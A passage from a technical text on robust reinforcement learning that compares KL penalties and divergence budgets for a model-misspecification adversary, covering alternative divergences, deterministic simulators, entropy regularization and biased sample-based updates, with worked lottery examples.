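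| 10 or 0 | Budget, ε = 0.41 | 5 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 5.49 |
| 1 or 0 | Budget, ε = 0.41 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The penalized adversary concentrates on the high-stakes transition and almost ignores the other, while the budgeted adversary distorts both equally. An agent facing the budgeted adversary would give up the small lottery, which has a nominal mean of 0.9, for a certain 0.6, but an agent facing the penalized adversary would keep the lottery.

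For large λ, the penalized value is approximately the mean of V minus Var(V)/(2λ). Subtracting λε and maximizing over λ gives the value under a budget ε, which is roughly the mean minus √(2ε) times the standard deviation. Multiplying all values by ten multiplies the mean and standard deviation by ten but the variance by a hundred. A policy trained with a per-step budget therefore stays the same when the designer changes the units of reward, unlike one trained with a fixed λ.

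Concentrating on high stakes avoids unnecessary caution, but real model error need not be larger where the stakes are higher. A worn gearbox slips on unimportant movements as well as important ones. Suppose an agent faces 100 of the small lotteries in a row and collects all the payoffs. With λ = 5, the adversary lowers the expected total only from 90 to about 88. If the simulator is wrong in the same way at every step and the real failure probability is 0.45, the expected total is 55. A per-step budget of 0.41 would have accounted for this loss. The constant weight is therefore better suited to errors that occur at some unknown steps than to an error that occurs at every step.

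### One budget for the whole trajectory

A constant weight does match a budget of another kind, one that limits the adversary's total discounted divergence:

D = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ KL(P̂ₜ‖P) ] ≤ B.

The expectation is over trajectories generated by the adversary's dynamics. The penalty in the penalized robust problem sums to exactly λD, so λ is the multiplier on this single constraint. The adversary does best when it allocates B so that an extra unit of divergence does the same damage everywhere, and λ is that common rate of damage.

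Suppose the agent faces the large lottery and then the small one, receives both payoffs, and does not discount. Its expected total payoff under the nominal dynamics is 9.9.

| Limit on the adversary | Failure probability, large lottery | Failure probability, small lottery | Total divergence | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 0.205 at each step | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 7.31 |
| Budget of 0.41 in total | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 6.37 |
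| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 6.37 |

The total budget and the penalty produce the same adversary. With the same total divergence, it does more damage than the adversary with separate budgets because it can move divergence to where it is most harmful.

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study a related shared budget that limits the combined size of all changes to the transition kernel, using Lp norms in place of KL. They prove that the resulting set is a union of infinitely many rectangular sets, each of which divides the budget among states and actions differently. The smallest rectangular set that contains the shared-budget set is larger by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of state-action pairs, and most of the extra volume consists of models in which many transitions are far from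 nominal at once.

Kumar and colleagues' budget weights changes at every state equally, whereas D weights each change by how often the agent is likely to encounter it. The difference matters for computation. Shared budgets generally lack the usual Bellman equation, and they need a special construction to evaluate even a fixed policy. With D, a designer who holds λ constant can use the ordinary penalized Bellman equation.

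### Conditions for the match

Ian Petersen, Matthew James and Paul Dupuis proved a version of this correspondence for stochastic control in 2000. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, extended it to discounted problems in continuous time. Write W(λ) for the agent's best value in the penalized problem from a given starting state, and K(B) for its best value against a total budget B. The two functions determine each other:

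K(B) = max over λ ≥ 0 of { W(λ) − λB },

W(λ) = min over B ≥ 0 of { K(B) + λB }.

The two equations need different conditions. For the first, with the policy fixed, the adversary's choice can be treated as a distribution over whole trajectories. The expected return is linear in that distribution, the divergence is convex, and a mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted. These are the usual conditions for replacing a constraint with a multiplier. So if the budgeted problem has a solution, some penalty weight gives the same policy and the same worst-case model.

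The second equation, which finds a budget for a given weight, requires two more conditions. First, the weight must exceed the breakdown point, below which the adversary can drive the penalized value to minus infinity. Bounded rewards guarantee this because they give the value a lower bound. Second, the agent must do equally well whether it moves before or after the adversary. Hansen and colleagues express the problem in terms of random shocks, so the adversary can move first by committing to one distribution of shocks, whatever the agent then does.

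The condition on the order of moves can fail in very simple problems. Suppose one random event, with a nominal probability of 0.1, decides the outcome of every option, and the agent has three:

- the lottery, which pays 10, or 0 if the event occurs;
- a certain 8;
- a hedge, which pays 8.9, or 3.9 if the event occurs.

With λ = 7, the hedge is worth 8.21, the lottery 8.07 and the certain amount 8, so the penalized agent takes the hedge. No budget leads to this choice. A budget lets the adversary raise the event's probability to some q, which is the same for the lottery and the hedge. The hedge is then worth 8.9 − 5q, which is always less than the larger of the lottery's 10 − 10q and the certain 8.

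The order of moves explains the failure. The adversary's best response to the hedge is to raise the event's probability to 0.185. If the adversary had to commit to that probability first, the agent would switch to the lottery, which would be worth 8.15. In many economic models the agent can vary its consumption or investment continuously, which makes the condition easier to satisfy. Reinforcement-learning agents often have only a few actions, in which case the condition is not guaranteed to hold. In general, the penalty can produce every policy that a total budget can, plus some that no total budget can.

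Even where a match exists, a designer usually can't calculate the matching weight λ in advance, because it depends on the policy the designer is still trying to find. With a total budget of 0.41, λ is 5 if the policy leads to the large lottery and 0.5 if it leads to the small one. If the policy leads to a certain payoff, the adversary has nothing to gain and λ is zero. Hansen and colleagues resolve this circularity by maximizing W(λ) − λB over λ, which means solving the penalized problem for several weights. Some programs instead adjust λ during training until the divergence reaches a target.

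The matching weight also depends on the starting state, because the agent can lose more return from some states than from others. With a fixed penalty weight, one policy is optimal from every state, but it corresponds to a different total budget from each. If the designer fixes the budget B instead, the best policy may depend on where the agent starts. More than one weight may match a given budget, and vice versa.

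### The same choice from different rankings

An observer may be unable to tell from a single decision whether an agent has a penalty or a budget. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2002), in *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion*, show that the two kinds of agent nevertheless rank plans differently. The agents' indifference curves, which connect plans an agent considers equally good, touch at the chosen plan but differ elsewhere.

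In the lottery, the adversary sets the failure probability to 0.45 under either a penalty of λ = 5 or a budget of ε = 0.41. If the prize rises from 10 to 10.1, both agents value the lottery at about 0.055 more, because both multiply the increase by the same success probability of 0.55. If the payoff after failure rises from 0 to 0.1, both add about 0.045. The two agents assign about the same value to any small change, and small changes determine the best plan when the options vary continuously.

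The budgeted and penalized agents disagree about large changes. Doubling the prize to 20 adds 5.49 to the budgeted agent's value but only 3.22 to the penalized agent's, because the penalized adversary responds to the higher stakes by making failure more likely, while the budgeted adversary is already at its limit. The budgeted agent also prefers a guaranteed payoff of 6 to the original lottery, and the penalized agent does not.

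Because a penalty and a budget can give the same policy, economists cannot infer from data on one decision which kind of preference produced it. A λ that reproduces a given budget on one set of rewards will generally not reproduce it on another, so engineers have reason to recheck a matched weight when the task changes.

### The dispute over time consistency

In *Recursive multiple-priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) object to total budgets because an agent that uses one may abandon its own plan. They require dynamic consistency, which means that if two plans do the same things today, and one is at least as good as the other in every situation that could arise tomorrow, the agent should consider that plan at least as good today. They prove that an agent that maximizes the worst case over a set of models satisfies this requirement for all plans only if the set is rectangular and the agent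 updates each model by Bayes' rule. A ball defined by total divergence is not rectangular.

The problem is easiest to see on unlikely branches. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of reaching the lottery, and the adversary's total budget is 0.2. Making failure certain there requires a divergence of 2.3, but this is weighted by the 1% chance, so it uses only about 0.023 of the budget. The set of permitted models therefore includes some in which the lottery always fails. If the agent reaches the lottery and still keeps every model from the original set, the adversary can concentrate entirely on this branch and make failure certain. The agent then values the lottery at 0, even if it had planned to accept the lottery.

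Hansen and colleagues avoid this by keeping track of how much of the budget remains. At each step, the adversary uses some divergence immediately and decides how much to leave for each possible next state. Christensen writes the rule, in discrete time, as

Bₜ = γ ( KL(P̂ₜ‖P) + E[Bₜ₊₁] ),

where the expectation uses the adversary's probabilities. The adversary cannot go back and recover divergence from branches that did not occur. With this rule, the agent carries out its original plan.

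Epstein and Schneider accept that this makes the chosen plan consistent, but not the agent's ranking of other plans. They also point out that behaviour can, oddly, depend on things that might have happened but did not. In their example, a consumer saves under two sets of prices that differ only in an event that does not occur. The consumer ends up with the same wealth and faces the same future prices in both cases, yet chooses differently.

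A coin toss gives a smaller version of this example. Heads leads to the lottery, the total budget is 0.2, and there is no discounting. If tails leads to an identical lottery, the adversary leaves 0.2 for each side and raises the failure probability after heads to 0.33. If tails leads to a guaranteed 9 instead, the adversary can do no damage there, so it leaves 0.34 for heads and raises the failure probability after heads to 0.42. An agent that has just seen heads faces the same lottery in both cases but is more cautious in the second.

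Epstein and Schneider propose enlarging the ball to the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Hansen and colleagues reply that this enlargement is immense. A total budget places almost no limit on what the adversary can do in a sufficiently unlikely event, so the enlarged set allows almost anything there. They add that every approach involves some commitment. A Bayesian commits to a prior, Epstein and Schneider to a rectangular set, and an agent with a total budget to what remains of it. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2006), the published version of the 2004 paper, describes its decision rules as "dynamically consistent in a useful sense".

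The reply is a valid objection to the proposed enlargement, but it does not remove the dependence on events that never happened. Epstein and Schneider also mention a simpler option, a KL ball around each one-step distribution. This is the per-step budget of robust reinforcement learning, and the reply does not apply to it.

An agent with a constant λ avoids the dispute because its Bellman equation uses only the current state and its possible successors. In the coin example with λ = 5, the failure probability after heads is 0.45 regardless of what could happen after tails. The objection applies only if the designer interprets λ as a fixed total budget and tries to keep it constant as circumstances change. Dynamic consistency remained difficult for economists who also want to keep a set of models. *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, which combines several simple models with a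 penalty on departures from each, attributes this difficulty to its use of relative entropy.

### The limit that a penalty implies

Although the penalized adversary may choose any dynamics, it never uses the most extreme ones. Tang, Liu and Xu (2025), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization*, show that with non-negative rewards its divergence at any step is at most

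(largest value of any next state) / λ.

The adversary can always leave the nominal model unchanged and incur no penalty. It therefore never incurs a penalty larger than the reduction in expected value it obtains. That reduction is at most the largest next-state value, so the penalty is too. In Tang and colleagues' setting, the dynamics are a weighted mixture of a few underlying distributions, and this limit applies to each distribution.

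In the analysis of learning from a fixed dataset, the data need to cover only the states that the best policy would visit under dynamics within the limit on divergence, rather than under every possible transition kernel.

The limit is a very loose estimate of the adversary's actual divergence. For the lottery with λ = 5, the limit is 10/5 = 2, but the adversary's divergence is only 0.41. A designer who set a budget equal to the limit, expecting the same adversary, would get a far stronger one, because a KL budget of 2 lets it raise the failure probability to about 0.95.

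The divergence has a tighter limit when λ is large compared with the range R of V. As risk aversion β = 1/λ rises, the divergence of the tilted distribution grows at a rate of β times the variance of V under that distribution. This variance is at most R²/4, so integrating this rate from zero to β gives a divergence of at most R²/(8λ²). The limit is 0.5 for the lottery with λ = 5, where the true divergence is 0.41, and 0.005 for the small lottery, where the true divergence is 0.002.

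### The case for each

The best argument for a budget is still that data can determine its size. *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (Aboussalah, 2026) does this for an investor unsure of the average return on US stocks. The KL budget covers every average return within a 95% confidence interval. With data from 1926 to 2026, an investor with logarithmic utility, whose relative risk aversion is 1, behaves like one who trusts the model but has a relative risk aversion of 1.76. With the same ratio of return to risk but only 18.66 years of data, the investor would hold no stock. The budget shrinks with more data, and a designer can explain its size to someone who knows nothing about the algorithm.

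In Aboussalah's model, the matching weight depends on the market as well as on the amount of doubt, so two investors with equally reliable data can need different weights.

However, the confidence interval covers only the error from limited data. It does not help when a simulator leaves out friction or assumes the wrong kind of contact between a robot's foot and the floor, because more simulated data would not reveal the mistake. In these cases the penalty has the advantage of needing no declared set, although λ is still a guess.

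The penalty also simplifies computation and analysis. A KL budget requires a search for the matching weight at every state and action, whereas the penalty fixes the weight beforehand. Tang and colleagues note that earlier guarantees for KL budgets assume that the matching weight never falls below some positive floor. This assumption is hard to check, and the error bounds grow exponentially as the floor gets lower. The weight can easily become small. In the stakes example, with a budget of 0.41, the weight falls from 5 to 0.5 when the lottery pays 1, and to 0.05 when the lottery pays 0.1. The penalty's error bounds also grow exponentially as λ shrinks, but the designer chooses λ and so knows its value.

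A designer who chooses a penalty can still report budgets. After training, a program can tilt the nominal probabilities at each state and record the divergence. An engineer can then see where the adversary intervened most and judge whether the simulator could plausibly be that wrong there.

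## Choosing the divergence and what it is measured on

A KL penalty on next states yields the entropic risk value. A designer can replace KL with another divergence, or apply the penalty to something else, such as the simulator's friction coefficient. These choices determine which errors the adversary can introduce, and they can matter more than the size of λ.

### KL, total variation and chi-squared

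Two common alternatives to KL are total variation and the chi-squared divergence:

TV(Q, P) = ½ Σ |Q(s′) − P(s′)|,

χ²(Q‖P) = Σ (Q(s′) − P(s′))² / P(s′).

Total variation is the amount of probability that the adversary moves. Chi-squared divides each squared change by the nominal probability, so a given change costs more when the outcome is rare. Tang and colleagues give one-step formulas for both. With a total variation penalty,

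min over Q of { E_Q[V] + λ TV(Q, P) } = E_P[ min(V, V_min + λ) ],

where V_min is the lowest value of any state. Moving a probability m from a state worth V to the worst state lowers the expected value by m(V − V_min) and adds a penalty of λm. The adversary therefore moves all of the probability if V exceeds V_min by more than λ, and none if V exceeds it by less. Each next state then contributes its own value or V_min + λ, whichever is smaller.

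With a chi-squared penalty,

min over Q of { E_Q[V] + λ χ²(Q‖P) } = max over α of { E_P[V_α] − Var_P(V_α)/(4λ) },

where V_α is the smaller of V and a truncation level α, and α ranges from the lowest value to the highest. If the adversary is weak, the best α is the highest value, so nothing is truncated and the result is the mean minus the variance over 4λ. The adversary then multiplies the probability of each outcome by 1 + (E[V] − V)/(2λ).

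If λ is small, this factor becomes negative for very good outcomes. Probabilities can't be negative, so the adversary gives those outcomes probability zero, and the truncation accounts for this. In the lottery with λ = 0.2, the formula without truncation gives −2.25, which is below the worst payoff. With the best truncation level, 4, it gives 1.8.

The table compares the three penalties on the lottery at λ = 5, assuming that no state is worth less than 0.

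| Penalty | Failure probability | Expected value | Expected value plus penalty | Divergence if an outcome of probability p becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.45 | 5.49 | 7.53 | log(1/p) |
| Total variation | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 1 − p |
| Chi-squared | 0.19 | 8.1 | 8.55 | (1 − p)/p |

The same λ produces a mild adversary under chi-squared and an overwhelming one under total variation, so a designer can't reuse a weight chosen for one divergence with another. *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that budgets have the same problem, since equal radii under different divergences need not describe comparable changes.

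When λ is large, halving it roughly converts a KL penalty to a chi-squared penalty, because the KL formula subtracts about Var(V)/(2λ) and the chi-squared formula subtracts Var(V)/(4λ). For the lottery, KL at λ = 20 gives 8.74 and chi-squared at λ = 10 gives 8.78. The conversion is less accurate at smaller weights. KL at λ = 5 gives 7.53, but chi-squared at λ = 2.5 gives 8.1.

No such conversion exists for total variation. In the lottery, the adversary does nothing at any weight above 10 and makes failure certain at any weight below 10. The total variation penalty also makes the agent ignore differences among good outcomes. At λ = 5, raising the prize from 6 to 10 doesn't change the lottery's value, because the formula caps both prizes at 5.

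This cap applies at every step, so it compresses the whole value function. The values of any two states can differ by at most the range of the immediate rewards plus γλ. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and λ = 5, this limit is 5.95, whereas ordinary values could differ by as much as 100. A total variation weight therefore has to be large compared with the differences in long-run value that should influence the agent's decisions.

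### Rare outcomes and impossible ones

The last column of the table explains much of the difference in behaviour. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 100, except for a one-in-a-million chance of an accident worth 0, and λ = 5. The KL adversary raises the probability of the accident to 0.998, and the agent values the action at about 69. The chi-squared adversary raises it only to 11 in a million, so the value stays at almost exactly 100. The total variation adversary makes the accident certain, and the value drops to 5.

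Chi-squared therefore suits a designer who trusts the simulator's estimates of rare disasters and wants a modest correction for ordinary variability, but it is a poor choice for one who doubts those estimates. Under a KL penalty, the adversary makes a rare disaster much more likely if the loss is large compared with λ. However, the multiplier on the odds grows exponentially with the loss, so one very bad state can dominate the agent's decisions.

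Huang and colleagues note that total variation lets the adversary put probability on outcomes that are impossible under the nominal distribution, while chi-squared, like KL, does not. Suppose the environment has a state worth −10, such as a broken robot, that the lottery never leads to under the nominal dynamics. At λ = 5, the lottery's value under total variation is now −5, because the adversary sends the agent to that state every time. Its values under KL and chi-squared don't change.

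This freedom is useful if the simulator may have left out a kind of accident, such as a snapped cable or a person stepping into the robot's path. But with total variation, the designer also has to accept that any transition can end in the worst state, even if that means a robot arm in one corner of a room lands in a pit at the other end of the building. KL is the better match if the simulator includes the right outcomes but may get their frequencies wrong, as with a known fault that may be more common in the field than in testing.

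The total variation formula also requires V_min, which an agent may not know if it has never visited the worst state. He and colleagues describe a common assumption that avoids this problem: the environment contains fail states, which give no reward and lead only to fail states. With non-negative rewards, V_min is then 0 and the formula becomes E[min(V, λ)]. Under this assumption, the worst shift is also known in advance to be towards the fail states.

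A change to the dynamics can be small under one divergence and large under another. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) uses the inequality that total variation is at most half the square root of chi-squared. A chi-squared divergence of 0.09, as in the lottery at λ = 5, therefore means that the adversary moved at most 0.15 of the probability (it moved 0.09). Total variation gives no such upper bound on chi-squared or KL. Moving a probability of one in a million to an outcome with zero probability under the nominal model gives a tiny total variation but an infinite KL and chi-squared divergence.

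Constant factors are another source of error. Some authors put a factor of ½ in front of chi-squared, and others omit the ½ from total variation. Either choice changes the penalty at a given λ by a factor of two.

### Wasserstein penalties

None of these three divergences depends on how far apart two states are. The Wasserstein distance does: it is the least average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Huang and colleagues give the formula for a Wasserstein budget, and dropping the budget term leaves the penalized version:

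min over Q of { E_Q[V] + λ W(Q, P) } = E_P[ min over y of { V(y) + λ‖y − s′‖ } ].

The adversary shifts each nominal next state s′ to the state y with the lowest sum of value and penalty. Suppose a robot's nominal next position is on a ledge, one metre from the edge. Any position on the ledge is worth 10 and a fall is worth 0. If λ is 5 per metre, pushing the robot over the edge lowers the value by 10 and adds a penalty of 5, so the position is worth 5 to the agent. At three metres from the edge, the penalty would be 15, more than the 10 lost in value, so the adversary does not push. Total variation at λ = 5 would treat the two positions identically.

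The formula evaluates the agent's value function at a shifted state, so *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* (2020) could use the same duality to connect robustness to changed dynamics with robustness to changed states.

A Wasserstein penalty suits errors of position or speed, where the real next state is probably near the simulated one. But the designer has to define a sensible distance between states. A robot's state may mix metres, radians and velocities, and two points on opposite sides of a thin wall are close even though the robot can't move between them. The minimum over y also requires a separate search at each nominal outcome, whereas KL needs only an average over those outcomes.

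### Deterministic simulators

Many physics simulators are deterministic, so each next-state distribution puts all its probability on a single point. Stein, Datar and Ay (2026) observe in *Well-Posed KL-Regularized Control via Wasserstein and Kalman-Wasserstein KL Divergences* that the KL divergence between two such distributions is infinite whenever the points differ, however close they are. A KL penalty on next states is therefore infinite whether the adversary moves a robot's foot by a micrometre or a metre. A chi-squared penalty is also infinite in both cases. Total variation and Wasserstein penalties remain finite, but there are also three ways to keep KL or something close to it.

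**Adding noise to the simulator.** If the next state has normally distributed noise, the adversary can shift that state's mean for a finite penalty, which grows with the square of the shift and inversely with the variance of the noise. The noise level therefore affects the adversary's strength as much as λ does. Halving the standard deviation quadruples the penalty for the same shift. Stein and colleagues study this effect in a different problem, where the controller itself is penalized for departing from passive dynamics. The penalty grows without bound as the noise vanishes, and they replace KL with variants based on transport distances, which stay finite.

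The placement of the noise also limits what the adversary can do. If the designer adds noise only to the joint velocities, the adversary can alter only those velocities. This can be an advantage because it excludes jumps that no physical force could cause.

The time step affects how heavily each kind of change is penalized. Peter Hansen (2021), in *New Formulations of Ambiguous Volatility with an Application to Optimal Dynamic Contracting*, explains that the standard KL penalty in continuous time lets the adversary change the drift of a process but not its volatility. Doubling the variance of normal noise adds ½(2 − 1 − log 2), or 0.153, to the divergence at every step, whatever its length. This adds about 15 per second at 100 steps per second and 153 at 1,000. The divergence from a steady push is the same per second at either rate, provided the total noise per second stays the same. An engineer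 who shortens the time step without adjusting λ therefore gets an adversary that pushes the robot but hardly ever makes its environment more erratic.

**The penalty can apply to a reweighting of the simulator's parameters.** The designer specifies a nominal distribution over friction, mass or motor strength, and the program draws one set of parameters for each episode. The adversary is penalized for the KL divergence between its distribution over parameters and the nominal one. The one-step identity still holds for a fixed policy, with the parameters in place of the next state and the expected return of the episode in place of V.

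This helps against an error that persists for a whole episode, which a constant penalty at each step handles poorly. In the example of 100 small lotteries, each worth 1 or 0, suppose the nominal distribution gives a 90% chance that all the lotteries in an episode have a failure probability of 0.1, and a 10% chance that they all have a failure probability of 0.45. The expected totals are 90 and 55, respectively. With λ = 5, the adversary raises the chance of the higher failure probability from 10% to 99%, and the expected total falls to about 55. When the adversary was penalized separately at each step, the same λ lowered the total only to about 88.

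The disadvantage is that the agent can't observe the parameters. It may have to infer them from earlier steps in the episode, so the best policy may need memory, and the simple penalized Bellman equation no longer applies. The adversary is also limited to parameter values that the nominal distribution includes. For example, if that distribution has no friction coefficients below 0.3, the agent gets no protection against more slippery surfaces such as ice.

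*Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also uses adjustable parameters, but it restricts the adversary to dynamics whose average Wasserstein distance from the reference dynamics stays within a budget. The method requires a simulator with adjustable dynamics but not an explicit formula for the reference dynamics.

The designer can **penalize the size of the disturbance input**. The adversary applies a force or torque, and the simulator computes the consequences as usual. This method doesn't require probabilities, so it works with a deterministic simulator. The adversary can produce only changes that some permitted force or torque could produce, so the designer has to decide where it may act. For normally distributed noise, a quadratic penalty on the input is the same as a KL penalty.

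### Structured penalties

Even when the divergence is finite, an adversary that can change every transition separately may choose combinations that no real environment would produce. Tang and colleagues respond by restricting the adversary to a few latent factors. They assume that the nominal dynamics have the form

P(s′|s, a) = Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a) μᵢ(s′),

where each μᵢ is a distribution over next states, and the weights φᵢ(s, a) are known, non-negative and add up to 1. The adversary may replace each μᵢ with another distribution μ̂ᵢ, but it can't touch the weights. Its penalty at a given state and action is

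λ Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a) D(μ̂ᵢ‖μᵢ),

where D is KL, total variation or chi-squared.

For example, suppose the floor is dry 80% of the time and wet 20% of the time. On a dry floor the robot always reaches the state worth 10, but on a wet floor it falls half the time and gets 0. The overall failure probability is 0.1, as in the lottery. With an ordinary KL penalty at λ = 5, the adversary raises this probability to 0.45, and the value is 7.53. With the structured penalty, the adversary can make wet floors more slippery, but it can't make the robot fall on dry floors or make wet floors more common. It raises the chance of a fall on a wet floor from 0.5 to 0.88, so the overall failure probability is 0.18 and the value is 8.57.

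The problem separates by factor, so a program can minimize the sum of expected value and penalty for each μᵢ, then combine the results with the weights φᵢ. At a given time step, the adversary makes the same change to a factor wherever it appears, so wet floors become more slippery throughout the building. With an unstructured penalty, the adversary could change each tile differently.

Structure helps only if it is correct. Suppose the designer instead describes the lottery as a mixture of two factors, one that always leads to 10 and one that always leads to 0, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Neither factor is random, so a KL adversary can't change anything and the value stays at 9. All three descriptions have the same nominal probabilities, but they differ in which part of the model the designer has declared trustworthy. Errors in that part are neither penalized nor protected against.

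Peter Hansen's penalty also lets the modeler specify what to trust. It equals the usual KL divergence if the adversary preserves a chosen average and is infinite otherwise. Hansen applies it to an investor who trusts the average return on a risky asset but doubts its volatility. With quadratic utility and normally distributed returns, the adversary leaves the mean unchanged and increases the variance. A roboticist could use the same penalty for a motor whose average output is well calibrated but whose fluctuations are poorly understood.

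### Penalizing the agent's policy

A KL or entropy term in a reinforcement-learning objective doesn't necessarily make the agent robust to altered dynamics. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the basis of the soft actor-critic algorithm, gives the agent a bonus for choosing its actions more randomly. Up to a constant, this is equivalent to penalizing the KL divergence of the agent's policy from a uniformly random one. That penalty applies to the agent's choice of actions, whereas a disturbance penalty applies to the adversary's choice of dynamics.

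A policy penalty has an adversary of its own, but one that alters rewards. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that the best policy under such a penalty is also optimal for a worst-case reward function, chosen by an adversary that pays for moving away from the original rewards. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which changes it can make. Write τ for the weight on the policy penalty and π₀ for the reference policy. In each state, the adversary may reduce the reward of each action a by any amounts Δ(a) that satisfy

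Σₐ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1.

A negative Δ(a) raises the reward of action a, and lowering the reward of one action requires raising that of another. The worst choice against a policy π is Δ(a) = τ log(π(a)/π₀(a)), which lowers the rewards of the actions that π chooses more often than π₀ does.

Suppose an agent with τ = 1 chooses between a certain reward of 8 and the lottery, which has a nominal mean of 9. It picks the lottery 73% of the time. The adversary lowers the lottery's reward by 0.38 and raises the certain reward by 0.62, so both are worth 8.62 and the agent is indifferent. The agent would behave the same way if the lottery were a guaranteed 9, because the policy penalty does not depend on the risk in the transition. An agent with a KL disturbance penalty at λ = 5 would always take the certain 8.

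Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, extend the protection to some altered dynamics. Let r be the reward the designer cares about, which must be positive, and T the number of steps in an episode. The agent trains on a more pessimistic reward,

r̄ = (1/T) log r(s, a) + H(s′|s, a),

where H is the entropy of the next state under the nominal dynamics. Write J for the expected total reward plus the entropy bonus. They prove that, for every kernel P̃ in a certain set,

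J(π; P̃, r) ≥ T exp( J(π; P, r̄) ).

Training on r̄ thus raises a guaranteed minimum for performance on r. The guarantee covers r, not r̄, so adding an entropy bonus to an existing program without changing its rewards does not give this guarantee for those rewards. The bound can also be loose. Without the entropy terms, it is T times the geometric mean of the rewards. If the rewards alternate between 1 and 9, the nominal total is 5T but the bound is 3T.

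The size of the permitted set depends on the policy's entropy, so a larger entropy bonus allows larger changes, and Eysenbach and Levine find robustness only when the bonus is relatively large. Their analysis of reward changes, however, led them to conclude that a larger bonus might make the policy less robust. Brekelmans and colleagues attribute this conclusion to the use of raw entropy instead of divergence from a reference policy. With raw entropy, the adversary in the example would raise both rewards to 9.31, so the agent would appear to be robust only to improvements. Using the divergence removes this anomaly without changing the policy.

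Eysenbach and Levine's adversary is also permitted a different set of dynamics from a KL adversary. Their measure depends on the ratio P/P̃, which becomes infinite when the adversary gives zero probability to a transition that is possible under the nominal model, whereas KL(P̃‖P) becomes infinite when the adversary makes possible a transition that has zero probability under the nominal model. For continuous states, the theorem doesn't cover deterministic simulators, because it requires the next state to have finite entropy.

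Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then put a barrier in the way. The policy from ordinary reinforcement learning almost always hit the barrier, while the maximum-entropy policy, which had learned many routes, often went around it. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because a solid barrier makes some previously possible movements impossible. The robot succeeded because it varied its routes, which helps when another route exists but does not discourage risky actions such as the lottery.

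## Solving for the policy without simulating the adversary

A program can solve the penalized robust problem without simulating the adversary, because the entropic risk value already includes the adversary's best response. If the designer knows the nominal probabilities, ordinary planning works after a one-line code change. Learning from samples takes more care, because the most obvious update silently removes the adversary altogether.

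### Value iteration with a known model

Value iteration starts from any guess, such as zero in every state, and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the penalized Bellman equation. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it works, and after each step it breaks down for good with probability 0.1. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 5, the estimated value of a working machine rises from 0 to 1, 1.80 and 2.43 in the first three rounds and settles at 4.28. Without an adversary, it would settle at 5.26. At the final value, the adversary raises the breakdown probability to 0.21. In the second round, the adversary raises the probability only to 0.12, because the estimated value lost in a breakdown is then just 1.

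At γ = 0.99, about 500 rounds reduce the error in the values to less than 1% of its initial size. Finding a good policy can take longer, because small errors in the values can lead the agent to choose a worse action at every step. If the values are off by α, the resulting policy's return can be up to 2γα/(1−γ), or 198α, below the best. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 100, and 986 rounds are enough to guarantee a policy within 1 of the best, according to a formula that Bahrami and colleagues use.

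The exponentials in the entropic risk value cause one practical problem. At λ = 0.1, a state worth 100 contributes exp(−1000), which a computer rounds to zero, and zero has no logarithm. The remedy is to subtract the lowest next-state value m before exponentiating and add it back afterwards:

−λ log E[exp(−V/λ)] = m − λ log E[exp(−(V − m)/λ)].

At least one of the exponentials is then exactly 1.

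Once the values have converged, tilting the nominal probabilities gives the worst-case kernel. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) gets the kernel this way, using the KL-penalized update in place of a KL budget, which would take more computation. It then uses one matrix inversion to compute how often the policy would visit each state under that kernel.

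### Why one sample is not enough

Q-learning, the classic method when the model is unknown, replaces the expectation over next states with the one next state the agent just observed. It forms a target from that state and moves its estimate a small step towards the target. The targets are noisy, but their average equals the expectation, so the noise cancels over many updates.

This argument fails for the penalized update because its logarithm is outside the expectation. With a single next state s′, the target is −λ log exp(−V(s′)/λ), which simplifies to V(s′), so the penalty weight λ cancels. In the lottery at λ = 5, the target is 10 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, so it averages 9 instead of 7.53. In the machine example, the program would settle at 5.26 for every λ, and the training curves would look normal because it would converge smoothly.

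Larger batches of next states reduce the error.

| Next states per target | Average target for the lottery, λ = 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 8.61 |
| 10 | 7.86 |
| 100 | 7.56 |
| Exact value | 7.53 |

The adversary can shift probability only between outcomes in the batch, so it has no effect on a batch of one. In the lottery, even a batch of ten contains no failure 35% of the time, and the target is then 10 for any λ. The average target is never too low, because the negative logarithm is convex, and this bias makes risky actions look safer than they are. For large batches of size n, the bias in the lottery is about 3.4/n.

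KL budgets have the same problem. According to *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026), model-free methods usually need many samples per update, and the number grows polynomially as the desired error shrinks. *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) removes the bias by randomizing the batch size. The algorithm computes an estimate from the whole batch and subtracts the average of the estimates from its two halves. With suitable weights, these differences add up on average to the exact value.

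When the designer chooses the penalty weight λ, exp(−V(s′)/λ) is a fixed function of the next state, so single samples give an unbiased estimate of its expectation. The program can average the exponential over samples and then take the logarithm. If the designer instead sets a budget for the divergence, the matching weight depends on the unknown distribution, so there is no single exponential to average.

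### Robust fitted-Z iteration

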